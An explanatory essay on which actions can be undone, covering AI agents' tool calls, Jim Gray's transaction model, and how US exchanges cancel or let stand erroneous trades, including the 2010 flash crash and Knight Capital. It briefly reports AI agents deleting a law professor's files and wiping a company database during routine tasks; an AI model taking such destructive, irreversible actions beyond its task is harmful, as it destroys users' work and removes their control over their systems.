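# What can and cannot be rolled back when automated systems act in the world

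## What it means to undo an action

An AI agent carries out a task by calling tools to run commands, edit files, or send messages. Each request it makes to a program or outside service is a tool call. Some tool calls only read information, while others change something. How far a mistaken change can be undone depends on what the call changed, who controls the thing now, and who has already noticed the change.

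Suppose an online shop gives an agent access to its files, payment account and mailbox. A customer, Ms Novak, receives a broken lamp, and the owner asks the agent to update the returns policy, refund her and email her the new text. The agent makes three mistakes. It overwrites the staff rota with the new policy. It refunds €80 to a different Ms Novak. It also mistypes the email address and attaches an employee's contract, which goes to a stranger.

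All three tool calls ran without errors, but the owner's options for undoing them are very different. If the shop kept a copy of the rota, the owner can write it back. This is restoration, which means putting the affected state back exactly as it was. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) uses "state", a database term, for the records and devices in a system whose values can change. For the €80, the owner can ask the wrong Ms Novak to return it, or write it off and pay the right one. Both are compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one and leaves a trace or a cost. An action is irreversible when neither restoration nor compensation is possible at a bounded cost, as with the contract, because the stranger has already read it. Reversal means any attempt to take an action back, by whichever route.

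Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, write these distinctions as algebra. Call the state of the world W and the action a. The action is reversible if there is an inverse, a⁻¹, such that doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves W as it was:

a⁻¹(a(W)) = W

An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action can bring the world to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no such further action exists or if it would take too much money or effort. Most of the difficulty is in deciding who must find the result acceptable. A shop may accept an €80 loss, but if a stranger sees an employee's contract and learns their salary, the shop can't accept that on the employee's behalf.

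Zhai and colleagues also separate the state of the world from the agent's own state, meaning its context and accumulated information. A developer can always rewind the agent by cutting its context back to an earlier step. The agent then has no record of the refund, but the €80 has still been paid out. Rewinding can even make things worse, because a restored agent may build a slightly different request for the same thing, which the server treats as new (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). In the shop's case, that could mean a second wrong refund.

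### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint that sorts tool calls on a five-level scale, give three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

1. Someone recorded the prior state in full, through a version history or a copy made before the action.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person stepping in.
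3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Restoring an earlier state requires several things at once, including a record of that state and the authority to return to it. An audit log may show exactly what an account held last Tuesday without giving anyone the right to change the account.

The change to the rota can be reversible. The agent has just written to the file, so it can normally write to it again, and the folder is private. Recovery then depends on whether a copy of the old version exists. In November 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was asked to renumber pages and deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. The files were recovered through Dropbox, an online file storage service, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law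 professor's entire syllabus* (2026). Without a copy, the same deletion would have been irreversible, so whether anyone can undo a command depends on what was saved beforehand as well as on the command itself.

Restoring a saved copy can erase later work, meaning legitimate changes that people make after the mistaken action. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four variants of a small text file. In each test, an agent edited the file, another person edited a separate paragraph, and then a recovery followed. Writing the whole saved copy back erased the other person's edit in all four. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's in all four. When both edits touched the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. These were synthetic files with one edit at a time, so the test doesn't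 measure how often recovery fails in real offices, but it shows that restoring a file exactly as it was can be the wrong goal when there is later work.

The shop cannot undo the refund because it has no authority to change a customer's account, even though the payment company has a record of the amount, the account and the time. The company that runs the account can undo it, because the account is an entry in its ledger. A ledger is a record kept by one operator in which an entry is the transaction itself, so changing the entry changes what the customer holds. Correcting a stock list, by contrast, does not move any boxes, because the list only describes what is on the shelves.

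Gray cites an old rule of bookkeeping that one never alters the books. A bookkeeper who finds an error notes it and adds a compensating entry, which corrects the balance and keeps both entries in the history.

The shop, then, can only compensate for the mistake. Gray's example is someone who has been paid too little, where the remedy is another transaction that pays the difference. An overpayment is harder to fix, because the remedy depends on the person who has the money. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes an agent's position after a mistaken payment in much the same way. The software that runs the agent has only an idempotency id (a label by which a service recognises a repeated request) and a compensation. If the wrong Ms Novak has spent the money and refuses to pay it back, the shop's loss is limited to €80 and some time.

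The email fully meets the first requirement, since the shop still has the contract and a complete copy of the message in its sent folder. But those copies don't help, because the shop has no authority over the stranger's inbox and the stranger has seen the contents. Deleting the message would not change what the stranger knows, which is why Waghmare and Sufi hold that no backup can undo a disclosure.

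Authors disagree on whether a sent email can be compensated. Zhai and colleagues say it can, by sending a correction, while *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses it as the standard example of an effect that cannot. Both can be right, about different emails. If the agent had told Ms Novak the wrong delivery date, a second message would repair nearly all the harm by correcting her false belief. The contract did harm because its contents were true, so a correction would not repair that harm.

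How easily an action can be undone depends on whether it has passed the commit, the moment it takes effect for others. Before the commit, reversal is usually trivial. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the examples of a ticked checkbox on an unsubmitted form and a draft still in a text field. After the commit, other people can see the result and start relying on it.

### Gray's division of actions

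Databases gave the commit its precise meaning. Gray, who wrote his 1981 paper at the computer maker Tandem, took the idea of a transaction from contract law, where parties negotiate for a while and then a signature or a handshake makes the deal binding. In a database, a transaction is a group of actions that stand or fall together. Either the transaction commits and all its effects persist, or it aborts and none of them survive. That raises the question of what an abort does to each action inside the transaction, and Gray divided actions by the answer:

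- **Unprotected:** the system need not undo or redo the action. Writing to a temporary file is an example.
- **Protected:** the system can undo the action, and must do so if the transaction aborts. Ordinary database updates belong here.
- **Real:** once done, nobody can undo it. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, and also the commit itself.

Protected actions rely on a log. Lindsay (2008), in *Jim Gray at IBM*, describes write-ahead logging, the version Gray worked out there in the 1970s. For example, a transaction might lower a balance from 500 to 420. Before the database writes the new balance to permanent storage, it writes a log entry there with both values. The transaction commits when the database appends a single commit record to the log. If the program crashes before that record exists, the database uses the log to restore the balance to 500.

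The database locks the balance until the commit so that other transactions can't see the 420. Gray explains that if a second transaction read the figure, acted on it and committed, undoing the first would require undoing the second, which by then would be impossible.

A database meets all three of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements by design. Its log fully records the prior state. The database program has the authority to undo changes because it makes every change to the data itself. Locks keep everyone else from seeing a change that might still be rolled back. This protection lasts only while those conditions hold, and it ends when the transaction commits. After that, only a compensating transaction can alter the result.

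A drilled hole never has this protection. Gray used the example in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, alongside a fired missile and a dollar bill that he hands to someone. A program could log that the metal was solid at certain coordinates, but it has no operation that makes the metal solid again. Writing back an old value restores a database because the database consists of such values, whereas the logged value only describes the metal. A program can drill a hole elsewhere, order a new sheet or have someone weld a patch, but each of these is a further action on a world that still has the first hole in it. Lindsay makes the same point with the missile, for which the compensation could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". That would correct the stock record but not undo the launch.

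Gray's 1981 paper illustrates undoing an action with the myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log that let him undo his entry. It could not undo his killing of the Minotaur, because the Minotaur was not a protected object.

Gray's categories need care when the actor is an AI agent. An edit to an ordinary file is usually unprotected, because nothing logs the old text. In the textbook Gray later wrote with Andreas Reuter, nobody may depend on the outcome of an unprotected action unless the surrounding application or a larger protected action controls it, according to the blogger muratbuffalo's (2024) summary, *Transaction models (Chapter 4. Transaction processing book)*. The shop's staff do depend on the rota. The refund is a protected action inside the payment company's database, but it has typically committed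 by the time the agent receives a response. The email becomes a real action on delivery. Real actions are not all irreversible, since the category covers both the missile and the dollar bill, which Gray can ask for and may well get back.

The closest thing in Gray's paper to a modern agent is a travel agent. A customer's single trip involves separate deals with an airline, a car rental company and a hotel, each of which commits on its own. If the customer cancels, the travel agent cannot unilaterally abort any of these deals and has to run a compensating transaction for each. Gray proposed that each booking step return the name and inputs of its own compensation, which the travel agent's system would log. If all else failed, the compensation might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

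*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same idea for AI agents by pairing each tool with one that offsets it. For example, it pairs a tool for booking flights with one for cancelling them, and the cancellation needs the confirmation reference that the booking returned. Designs like this are still uncommon. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it coded expose any rollback mechanism. It also explains that outside effects often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them.

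### Errors at machine speed

People issue wrong refunds too, but an automated system can issue many more before anyone notices. Suppose the shop's agent picks customers by surname alone. A clerk making the same mistake would probably hear from an angry customer after a few dozen refunds. An agent that issues one refund a second would have issued 3,600 under the same faulty rule by the time the first complaint arrived an hour later. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has already launched agents that process refunds (PYMNTS, *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, 2026). Most of the outside services that agents call don't limit the speed or volume of their requests. *Tracking State Footprints* points out that these services were built for clients working at a human pace, whose requests are infrequent, deliberate and mostly correct, whereas agents send many in parallel.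 Even a single call can do serious damage, as when a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, 2026).

Scale affects compensation more than restoration. If the agent had overwritten 3,600 private files and the shop had copies of them all, one script could restore them in minutes, provided nobody had edited them since. To recover 3,600 refunds, the shop has to write to thousands of people, any of whom can refuse, and the longer this takes, the more time they have to spend the money.

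## How an exchange cancels trades

A stock exchange can cancel thousands of mistaken trades without asking anyone to return money. If a broker's program sells shares at $37.50 when the last sale was at $40, the exchange that matched the order can declare the sale void, and the buyer cannot veto the decision. Traders also call this busting or breaking a trade.

US exchanges all cancel trades in much the same way. The Texas Stock Exchange (TXSE) has harmonised its rule with those of its competitors, according to its July notice, *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026). The steps below come from the *Clearly Erroneous Rule* in force at IEX, another US exchange.

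### Asking for a review

An exchange deals only with its members, which are brokers and trading firms, so an investor who mistyped an order has to go through a broker. The request to cancel a trade must come from the member that sent the mistaken order. It has to reach the exchange in writing within 30 minutes of the trade and give the time, the stock's symbol, the number of shares, the price, whether the shares were bought or sold, and why the member thinks the trade was an error.

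The deadline for requesting a cancellation extends to at most 60 minutes after the trade if another exchange passed the order on to IEX. An official may also accept a late request, within the same 60-minute limit, if the price was more than three times as far from normal as the rule requires for a cancellation.

A trader normally has 30 minutes from each trade to request a review. If a faulty program starts at 10:00 and nobody notices until 11:00, its owner can normally no longer contest trades made before 10:30, and loses the chance to contest more with every minute spent looking for the cause. For those trades, the owner depends on an exchange officer, who can start a review without a request. The officer must generally act within 30 minutes of detecting the error, but in extraordinary circumstances has until regular trading opens the next trading day.

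Once a request arrives, the exchange tells the other side of the trade, generally within 30 minutes. The official may ask either party for supporting information, which is due within another 30 minutes, and each party may ask to see what the other sent. The official then decides, unless the two parties agree to withdraw the request, in which case the trade stands.

### The reference price

The official first needs a reference price to measure the suspect trade against, usually the last sale before it on any US exchange.

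The last sale can be a poor reference price when the error itself is moving the stock's price. Suppose a runaway program sells a stock down from $40 to $32, with each sale 1% below the one before. An official who compared only consecutive sales would find nothing wrong. When an error affects twenty or more stocks, the exchanges may therefore agree to use prices from a moment before the trouble began. With fewer stocks, an official may still choose a different reference price if there was important news, extreme volatility, a long shortage of buyers and sellers, or a widespread system fault.

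When the exchanges proposed this discretion in 2010, two commenters told the regulator that it undercut the aim of making cancellations predictable. BATS, one of the exchanges, replied that some discretion was "critical" because the last sale is sometimes the wrong price to use. A fixed rule for choosing the price lets everyone work out in advance which trades will stand, but it can produce an absurd result in fast markets, where people most need a sensible one.

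### The percentage test

The rest is arithmetic. The SEC (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, approved a common set of thresholds in September 2010. An exchange cancels a mistaken trade if its price is at least this far from the reference price:

- 10% for stocks with a reference price up to $25
- 5% above $25 and up to $50
- 3% above $50
- 10% at any price if the error affects five to nineteen stocks within five minutes
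- 30% at any price if it affects twenty or more

The first three figures were already in the exchanges' rules. But exchanges had been free to pick a higher cut-off after the event, as they did with 60% on 6 May 2010, and the new rules removed most of that freedom. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the regulator, argued in an SEC (2010) press release that firms manage their risks better if they have "certainty in advance as to which trades will be broken".

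For a stock with a reference price of $40, the exchange cancels an isolated mistaken trade only if its price is off by at least 5%, or $2. It cancels a sale at $37.50, which is 6.25% too low. A sale at $38.50 is only 3.75% too low, so it stands, and the seller loses $1.50 a share. If the same program made the mistake in twenty stocks at once, the threshold would be 30%, or $12. The exchange would then cancel only sales at $28 or below, so the sale at $37.50 would stand too.

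| Stocks affected | Threshold | Sales cancelled at | Purchases cancelled at |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to four | 5% | $38 or below | $42 or above |
| Five to nineteen | 10% | $36 or below | $44 or above |
| Twenty or more | 30% | $28 or below | $52 or above |

The more stocks an error touches, the less of it an exchange will undo. A sudden fall in one stock is often a typing error, but a fall in twenty may be a real change in what investors think the stocks are worth. Cancelling many trades also leaves many people unsure of what they own, and IEX cites the need for immediate finality in events that involve many stocks.

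The test also measures only price, although the IEX definition of a clearly erroneous trade includes an obvious error in the number of shares or the choice of stock. If a program buys 100,000 shares instead of 1,000 at ordinary prices, no trade is far enough from the reference price to qualify. The trading firm Knight Capital had to keep most of the trades that its faulty program made in 2012 because they did not meet the thresholds.

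Fixed thresholds can cause problems at their boundaries. One commenter in 2010 asked which percentage would apply to a stock that began the day at $25.01 and then fell, since the threshold rises from 5% to 10% when the price falls to $25. The same commenter worried that a trader who wanted more trades to stand could cause an erroneous trade in one extra stock and push the whole event into the 30% category. The SEC approved the rules anyway as "a productive first step".

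### Decision, notice and appeal

The official can either declare the trade null and void or leave it alone. The official generally decides within 30 minutes of the complaint, and at the latest by the start of regular trading the next day. The exchange promptly tells both parties the decision and removes a cancelled trade from the consolidated tape, the public record of trades across all US exchanges.

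In 2010, one commenter wanted a rule requiring exchanges to tell the whole market quickly about reviews, so that no group of traders learned of a cancellation before the others. BATS answered that it already emailed its members about significant reviews, but avoided sending a notice about every trade under review. The SEC decided that prompt notice by email, phone or website should generally be enough, and promised to keep working on transparency.

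A member that disagrees with the decision can appeal within 30 minutes of being told of it. The appeal goes to a panel made up of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or someone that officer appoints, and representatives of two other members. Nobody affiliated with a party to the trade may sit on the panel. The panel usually rules the same day, and its ruling is final within the exchange. If it upholds the original decision, the member that appealed pays $500, which is little for a trading firm but enough to discourage appeals over a few dollars. The parties can still take their dispute to arbitration.

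When several exchanges rule together on an event involving a great many trades, their ruling cannot be appealed. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has a similar rule for trades made away from the exchanges. In these cases the exchanges accept some wrong decisions in return for a quick answer.

### What settlement adds

Canceling a trade is simple partly because it happens before settlement, when money and securities change hands for good. US stock trades settle one business day after they are made. Until then, the buyer owes money and the seller owes shares, and both debts disappear if the exchange voids the trade. After settlement, the exchange would have to recover shares from a buyer who owns them outright and may have sold them.

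Trades settle after one business day, and the cancellation procedure can take up nearly all of that time. For a trade on Monday, the official's final deadline is Tuesday's opening, and a late appeal may run into Tuesday, the day the trade settles.

The limit on cancelling trades is strictest for errors that last several days. If a company's stock trades for days on badly wrong information about it, such as a misstated number of shares, IEX can treat all of those trades as one event and cancel them together, except for any that have reached their settlement date. IEX last amended the rule in 2022, when stocks settled two business days after the trade. If stocks settle after one day and an exchange discovers on Wednesday evening an error that began on Monday, a literal reading of the rule lets it cancel only Wednesday's trades. Faster settlement reduces the risk that a buyer or seller defaults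 before the trade settles, but it also shortens the time in which anyone can reverse the trade.

### Price bands

Several commenters in 2010 thought the exchanges should prevent bad trades instead of cancelling them afterwards. One predicted that price limits "would virtually eliminate clearly erroneous trades". The exchanges adopted such limits on a trial basis in 2012 and permanently in 2019, under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD).

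The scheme sets price bands, which are moving upper and lower limits outside which a stock may not trade. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the formula:

Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price in this formula is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and it changes only when the new average differs from the old one by at least 1%. For stocks above $3, the percentage is 5% for larger companies and some funds and 10% for the rest. Cheaper stocks get wider bands, and the bands of larger stocks double in the last 25 minutes of the day. A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25 for most of the day.

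The price bands also have to let real changes in value through. A stock enters a "limit state" when its lowest offer falls to the lower band or its highest bid rises to the upper band. If nobody fills or withdraws that quote within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes, which gives people time to decide whether the new price makes sense. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so about eight in nine limit states ended within 15 seconds.

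If the $40 stock in the earlier example belongs to a large company, its lower band is $38, the same as the old cancellation threshold. The faulty program's order to sell at $37.50 cannot execute at that price, so the exchange has nothing to cancel. This is a much better outcome because the buyer never has a trade that is later cancelled.

In 2022 the exchanges cut back their cancellation rules to match, so a trade inside the price bands now normally stands. NYSE Arca, an exchange in the New York Stock Exchange group, proposed limiting reviews during regular hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern, because the bands already provide similar protection, according to its filing on govinfo, the US government's document site.

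Some trades that exchanges used to cancel now stand. If the $40 stock belongs to a smaller company, its band is 10%, so a sale at $37.50 goes through. For a large stock at $100, the old threshold was 3% but the band is 5%, so a mistaken sale at $96 also stands. The exchanges gave up these corrections in return for knowing immediately that a trade is final.

The Texas Stock Exchange lists the reviews that remain during regular hours. They cover cases where the bands could not do their job:

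- The stock has no bands. The scheme excludes rights and warrants, for example, which are securities that entitle the holder to buy shares.
- The bands were missing at the time, a fault at the exchange let a trade through outside them, or the trade took place after the stock's main exchange had ordered a halt.
- The reference price was itself wrong. This can happen with a new issue, after a corporate action such as a stock split, or when a stock resumes after a pause without an auction.

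The New York Stock Exchange used the second kind of review on 24 January 2023, after a manual error in its disaster recovery settings caused 2,824 stocks to begin trading without the usual opening auction. The first trade of the day in each stock had to set the bands, so no band limited that trade, and more trades followed before the bands reached the exchange. The exchange started the review itself and cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 stocks, according to its statement in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023). It cancelled trades only if they were made before the bands arrived and were further from the reference price than the bands would have allowed.

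The exchange finished cancelling trades the next day. Stocks then took two business days to settle, so the second batch of cancellations came a day before settlement. Today it would fall on the settlement date. The exchange left about 1,369 other trades standing but marked them as aberrant on the tape, so they would not count towards the day's highest or lowest price. This corrected the public statistics without changing what anyone owned.

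### Trading at night

Cancellation rules matter even more at night. US exchanges opened their first overnight sessions at 9 p.m. Eastern on Sunday 6 December 2026 (Randall, 2026, *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets*). Five exchange groups took part, including NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and Cboe. Trading now runs 23 hours a day from Sunday evening to Friday evening, with a break from 8 to 9 p.m.

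Private trading venues had offered overnight trading for years, but few people used it. Trades between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. made up about 0.8% of the value of US share trading in the second quarter of 2026. With fewer buyers and sellers, a mistaken order moves the price further. For the large companies in the S&P 500, the gap between the best buying and selling prices is about three times as wide at night. The exchanges accept only limit orders overnight, which name the worst price the sender will take. This rule prevents one common kind of accident.

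The bands at night are wider than those in the day, and they do not move. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) uses two reference prices, the official closing price and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. It sets the lower band 20% below the lower price and the upper band 20% above the higher one. If a stock closed at $40 and last sold at $41 before 7:45 p.m., it can trade between $32.00 and $49.20 all night. Using two prices allows for news that companies release after the close.

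For cheaper stocks, the band must extend at least $3 from the reference price in each direction if the stock closed at $1 or more, and at least $1 if it closed below $1. For a $10 stock, this puts the limits 30% above and below the reference price. For a $2 stock, the upper limit is $5 and there is effectively no lower limit, because $3 below $2 is less than zero.

The bands do not trigger automatic pauses. A stock's main exchange may halt trading in it, but the halt lasts for the rest of the night because the exchanges doubted that enough people would be trading to hold a reopening auction. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges estimated from past trading on Blue Ocean, the largest overnight venue, that the bands would affect about one stock or fund a day and less than 0.1% of volume. That evidence is weak because Blue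 Ocean already rejected orders more than 20% from its own reference price, so the exchanges could not see those orders and had to count trades beyond 18% instead. They plan to replace the fixed bands with sliding ones in 2027, once they have their own data.

Bands this wide let through many trades that are obvious mistakes, so the exchanges brought back cancellation for the night. The SEC approved this for Nasdaq in April (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2026). Nasdaq had explained in a proposal published in January (Federal Register, 2026) that it uses cancellation to deal with volatility when other protections are not in force, and that a dedicated night team would handle requests. NYSE Arca reviews overnight trades on the same basis as those in its early and late sessions, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the rule change, *NYSE Arca Launches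 Overnight Trading Hours*.

IEX's percentages for early and late trading are double the daytime ones: 20% for stocks up to $25, 10% up to $50 and 6% above that. If the same figures apply at night, the exchange will not execute a sale of a $40 stock at $31. It will execute a sale at $35 but can cancel it on request, while a mistaken sale at $37 stands.

If a program misprices twenty stocks rather than one at 2 a.m., the cancellation threshold is 30%, or $28 for the $40 stock. The band blocks trades below $32, so the exchange would normally have nothing to cancel, and the program's owner would bear losses of up to 20% on each stock. The 30-minute deadline still applies, so a firm that lets a program trade overnight needs someone awake to notice the mistake and file the request.

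The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. because many companies publish results before the market opens, and the exchanges wanted prices to respond freely. From then until 9:30 a.m., and again from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m., stocks trade without any of these bands, and cancellation is the main remedy for a trade at a wildly wrong price.

### What makes cancellation possible

An exchange meets only two of Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements for exact restoration. It has the record and the authority, but the whole market can see a trade within moments. Cancellation works anyway, for the two parties at least, because of five conditions:

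1. **One complete record.** The exchange matched the orders, so it knows the price, size, time and both sides of every trade. Its record is a ledger, so voiding an entry voids the trade itself. This is how the New York Stock Exchange could pick out 4,341 trades by time and price.
2. **Known parties.** Every trade has a member on each side, and the exchange knows how to reach both. Customers deal with their own brokers, so the exchange never has to find a stranger.
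3. **An operator with power under agreed rules.** Members accept the exchange's rules when they join, including its right to void their trades. The shop from earlier had no such right over the wrong Ms Novak's account. Agreed power does not prevent disputes about its use, as the London Metal Exchange found after it cancelled a morning's nickel trades in 2022.
4. **Interchangeable assets.** One share of a company is as good as another share of the same class. A buyer who loses a purchase to a cancellation can buy the same thing again, though perhaps at a higher price. This would not be true of a house or a signed painting.
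5. **Time before settlement.** The exchange acts while the trade is still a pair of promises. If buyers received their shares and sellers their cash the instant they traded, a cancellation would have to take both back, from accounts that might already be empty.

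## What cancelling trades leaves undone

An exchange that voids a trade cannot undo what the buyer and seller did in the meantime, or what other people did after seeing the price. In May 2010 US exchanges voided the worst trades of a crash and let the rest stand. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange left a broker with nearly all the trades that its faulty program had made there. In 2022 the London Metal Exchange voided a whole morning's nickel trades because of a market crisis, not a software failure.

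### The crash of 6 May 2010

At about 2:40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in five minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Bids for shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, dropped from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Shares in the auction house Sotheby's traded at almost $100,000 each.

Many of these absurd prices came from "stub quotes". Exchanges required firms called market makers to offer to buy and to sell all day. A firm that did not want to trade could meet this duty by bidding one cent or asking for $100,000. When the serious bids ran out, orders to sell at any price were matched with the stub quotes.

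The exchanges voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets. The securities included 227 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments whose shares trade like a company's. The exchanges took each security's last price at or before 2:40 and voided trades in the next 20 minutes that were at least 60% away from it. At the 2:40 prices, the shares in the cancelled trades were worth $212.4 million.

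Traders had to wait to learn that figure. The SEC said officials from the exchanges were still working out a common standard when the markets closed, an hour after the last of these trades. The exchanges had spent the time choosing the percentage. BATS later told the regulator that choosing the reference price had "nothing to do" with the delay. The exchanges typically used 10% to 20% for an isolated error, but chose a much higher percentage this time. Until they agreed, someone who had bought a $40 share for $15 could not know whether they owned it.

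Under any cut-off, people on either side of it fare very differently. If a stock was at $40 at 2:40, someone who sold at $16 had the trade cancelled and lost nothing, while someone who sold at $16.10 lost $23.90 a share. Procter & Gamble fell from more than $60 to $39.37 in three and a half minutes and was back above $60 about a minute later. Because the fall was 36%, the exchanges cancelled none of those trades, and whoever sold at the bottom lost about $22 a share to the buyer.

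Far more badly priced trades stood than were cancelled. The staff counted about 87,000 sales at prices 10% to 60% below the 2:40 level, and about 14,500 at prices more than 60% below it. Sellers in the first group received $656 million. Based on the staff's breakdown, they would have received $107 million to $210 million more at the 2:40 prices. Part of that gap reflects the general fall in the market, but the upper figure is close to the value of all the shares in the cancelled trades.

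The exchanges also rescued short sellers, not only frightened savers. About 42% of the cancelled trades were short sales, in which the seller sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later. A short seller who sold at one cent had made a terrible trade, and the cancellation erased it.

### Hedges that lost one side

Cancelling trades left some traders who had made no mistake worse off. A firm that buys during a crash will often hedge by selling something nearly identical at the same moment, so that it neither gains nor loses from a general rise or fall in prices. If an exchange voids one of the two trades, the firm still has the other and is exposed to those price changes.

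Suppose a fund's shares were worth $40 before the crash. An investor sells 10,000 of them at $15. The buyer immediately hedges by selling 10,000 borrowed shares of a twin fund at $36. Minutes later both funds trade at $39. The table gives each side's gain or loss at that price.

| What the exchange does | Investor who sold at $15 | Hedged buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the trade stand | −$240,000 | +$210,000 |
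| Cancels it | $0 | −$30,000 |
| Changes the price to $36 | −$30,000 | $0 |

In every row the buyer and seller together are down $30,000, because a third person bought the twin fund at $36 and made that much. The exchange's decision only settles how the buyer and seller divide the loss. Cancelling the trade takes away the buyer's windfall, which few people would mind, but it also leaves the buyer with a loss on a position that was safe until the exchange intervened.

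The trading firms Knight Capital and GETCO, the broker Newedge and the fund manager BlackRock asked the SEC in 2010 to have exchanges adjust the prices of erroneous trades instead of cancelling them (SEC, *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions*, 2010). The trade would then stand at a price in line with the market, so the buyer would still own the shares and any hedge against them would still work. GETCO added that uncertainty about cancellations does the most damage in volatile markets, because firms trade less until they know what they hold.

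The SEC did not adopt the idea, but did not argue that it was wrong. It promised further work on how exchanges resolve errors and said the new cancellation rules should not wait.

Price adjustment can hold people to a price they never agreed to. The buyer in the example agreed to pay $150,000 for 10,000 shares, but at $36 a share owes $360,000. A hedged firm can pay that from its sale of the twin fund, but a private investor with $150,000 in an account can't. Cancellation is therefore better for the investor and adjustment for the firm, but the exchange doesn't know which kind of buyer made a given trade.

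The fear of a cancellation may also make a crash worse. When prices plunged on 6 May, some firms' automated systems shut down, and people had to decide whether to restart them. According to the two agencies' final report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms said they considered the chance that exchanges would break their trades and leave them with one side of a hedge. They also worried about faulty data, their own losses and the capacity of their systems, so nobody can tell how many stayed out because of cancellations alone. But a falling market needs buyers, and the rule gave them a reason to hesitate.

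A decision to let trades stand can also be reversed. In June 2010 several brokerage firms received ten times the correct number of a type of US Bancorp preferred share, a class that usually pays a fixed dividend. The shares then traded for three days at about $80 instead of about $800. The New York Stock Exchange's rule required it to act by the next morning, and on 23 July it announced that the trades would stand. Four days later it reinterpreted the rule to treat all three days as one event and cancelled the trades, about six weeks after they were made and long after the usual settlement date. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011) describes these events. IEX's current rule for errors that last several days would not allow such a late cancellation, because it applies only until settlement.

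### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two years after asking for price adjustment, Knight Capital needed a remedy for its own trades. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once it filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

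For a new service starting on 1 August 2012, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had formerly switched on a function called Power Peg. They meant to replace that function with new code on all eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

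When the market opened, the eighth server applied the flag's old meaning and began to trade. With no counter to track filled orders, it kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 others.

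City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six of them. A few prices had moved wildly. Shares in the tiny company Wizzard Software, for example, went from $3.50 to $14.76. But under the 2010 rules, when an error affected twenty or more stocks, trades could be cancelled only if the price had moved by at least 30%, and most of Knight's trades were at prices that had moved far less. Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the positions it had built up. The loss was ruinous because Knight had made so many trades, almost all of which looked ordinary individually.

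Knight therefore bore the loss almost alone. Its shares fell by a third that day, and the SEC later fined it $12 million. Eleven months after the accident, its parent company merged with GETCO. Adjusting prices would not have saved Knight either, at least if the exchanges had used the same thresholds to decide which prices to adjust.

Knight's trades also affected other investors. The SEC found that in 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the volume. Some people got worse prices than they would have without Knight's orders, and others got better ones. If Knight's program pushed a $20 stock up by 10% and an investor bought 500 shares at that moment, the investor overpaid by $1,000, possibly to another investor who had never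 dealt with Knight. To correct that trade, an exchange would have to work out what the price would have been without the faulty program, which nobody can observe.

Knight's engineers made things worse during the 45 minutes by rolling back a software update. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. This restored the servers to their state of a few days earlier, but incoming customer orders now carried the reused flag. Without the new code, the flag switched on Power Peg on those servers as well.

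Restoring a saved state can fail in this way even when the copy is perfect. The old code had been harmless the week before because no order carried the flag. Anyone who rolls back one part of a system has to check what the other parts now send it. The engineers also reversed the wrong change, since the seven servers had been working correctly and the fault came from Knight's failure to update the eighth.

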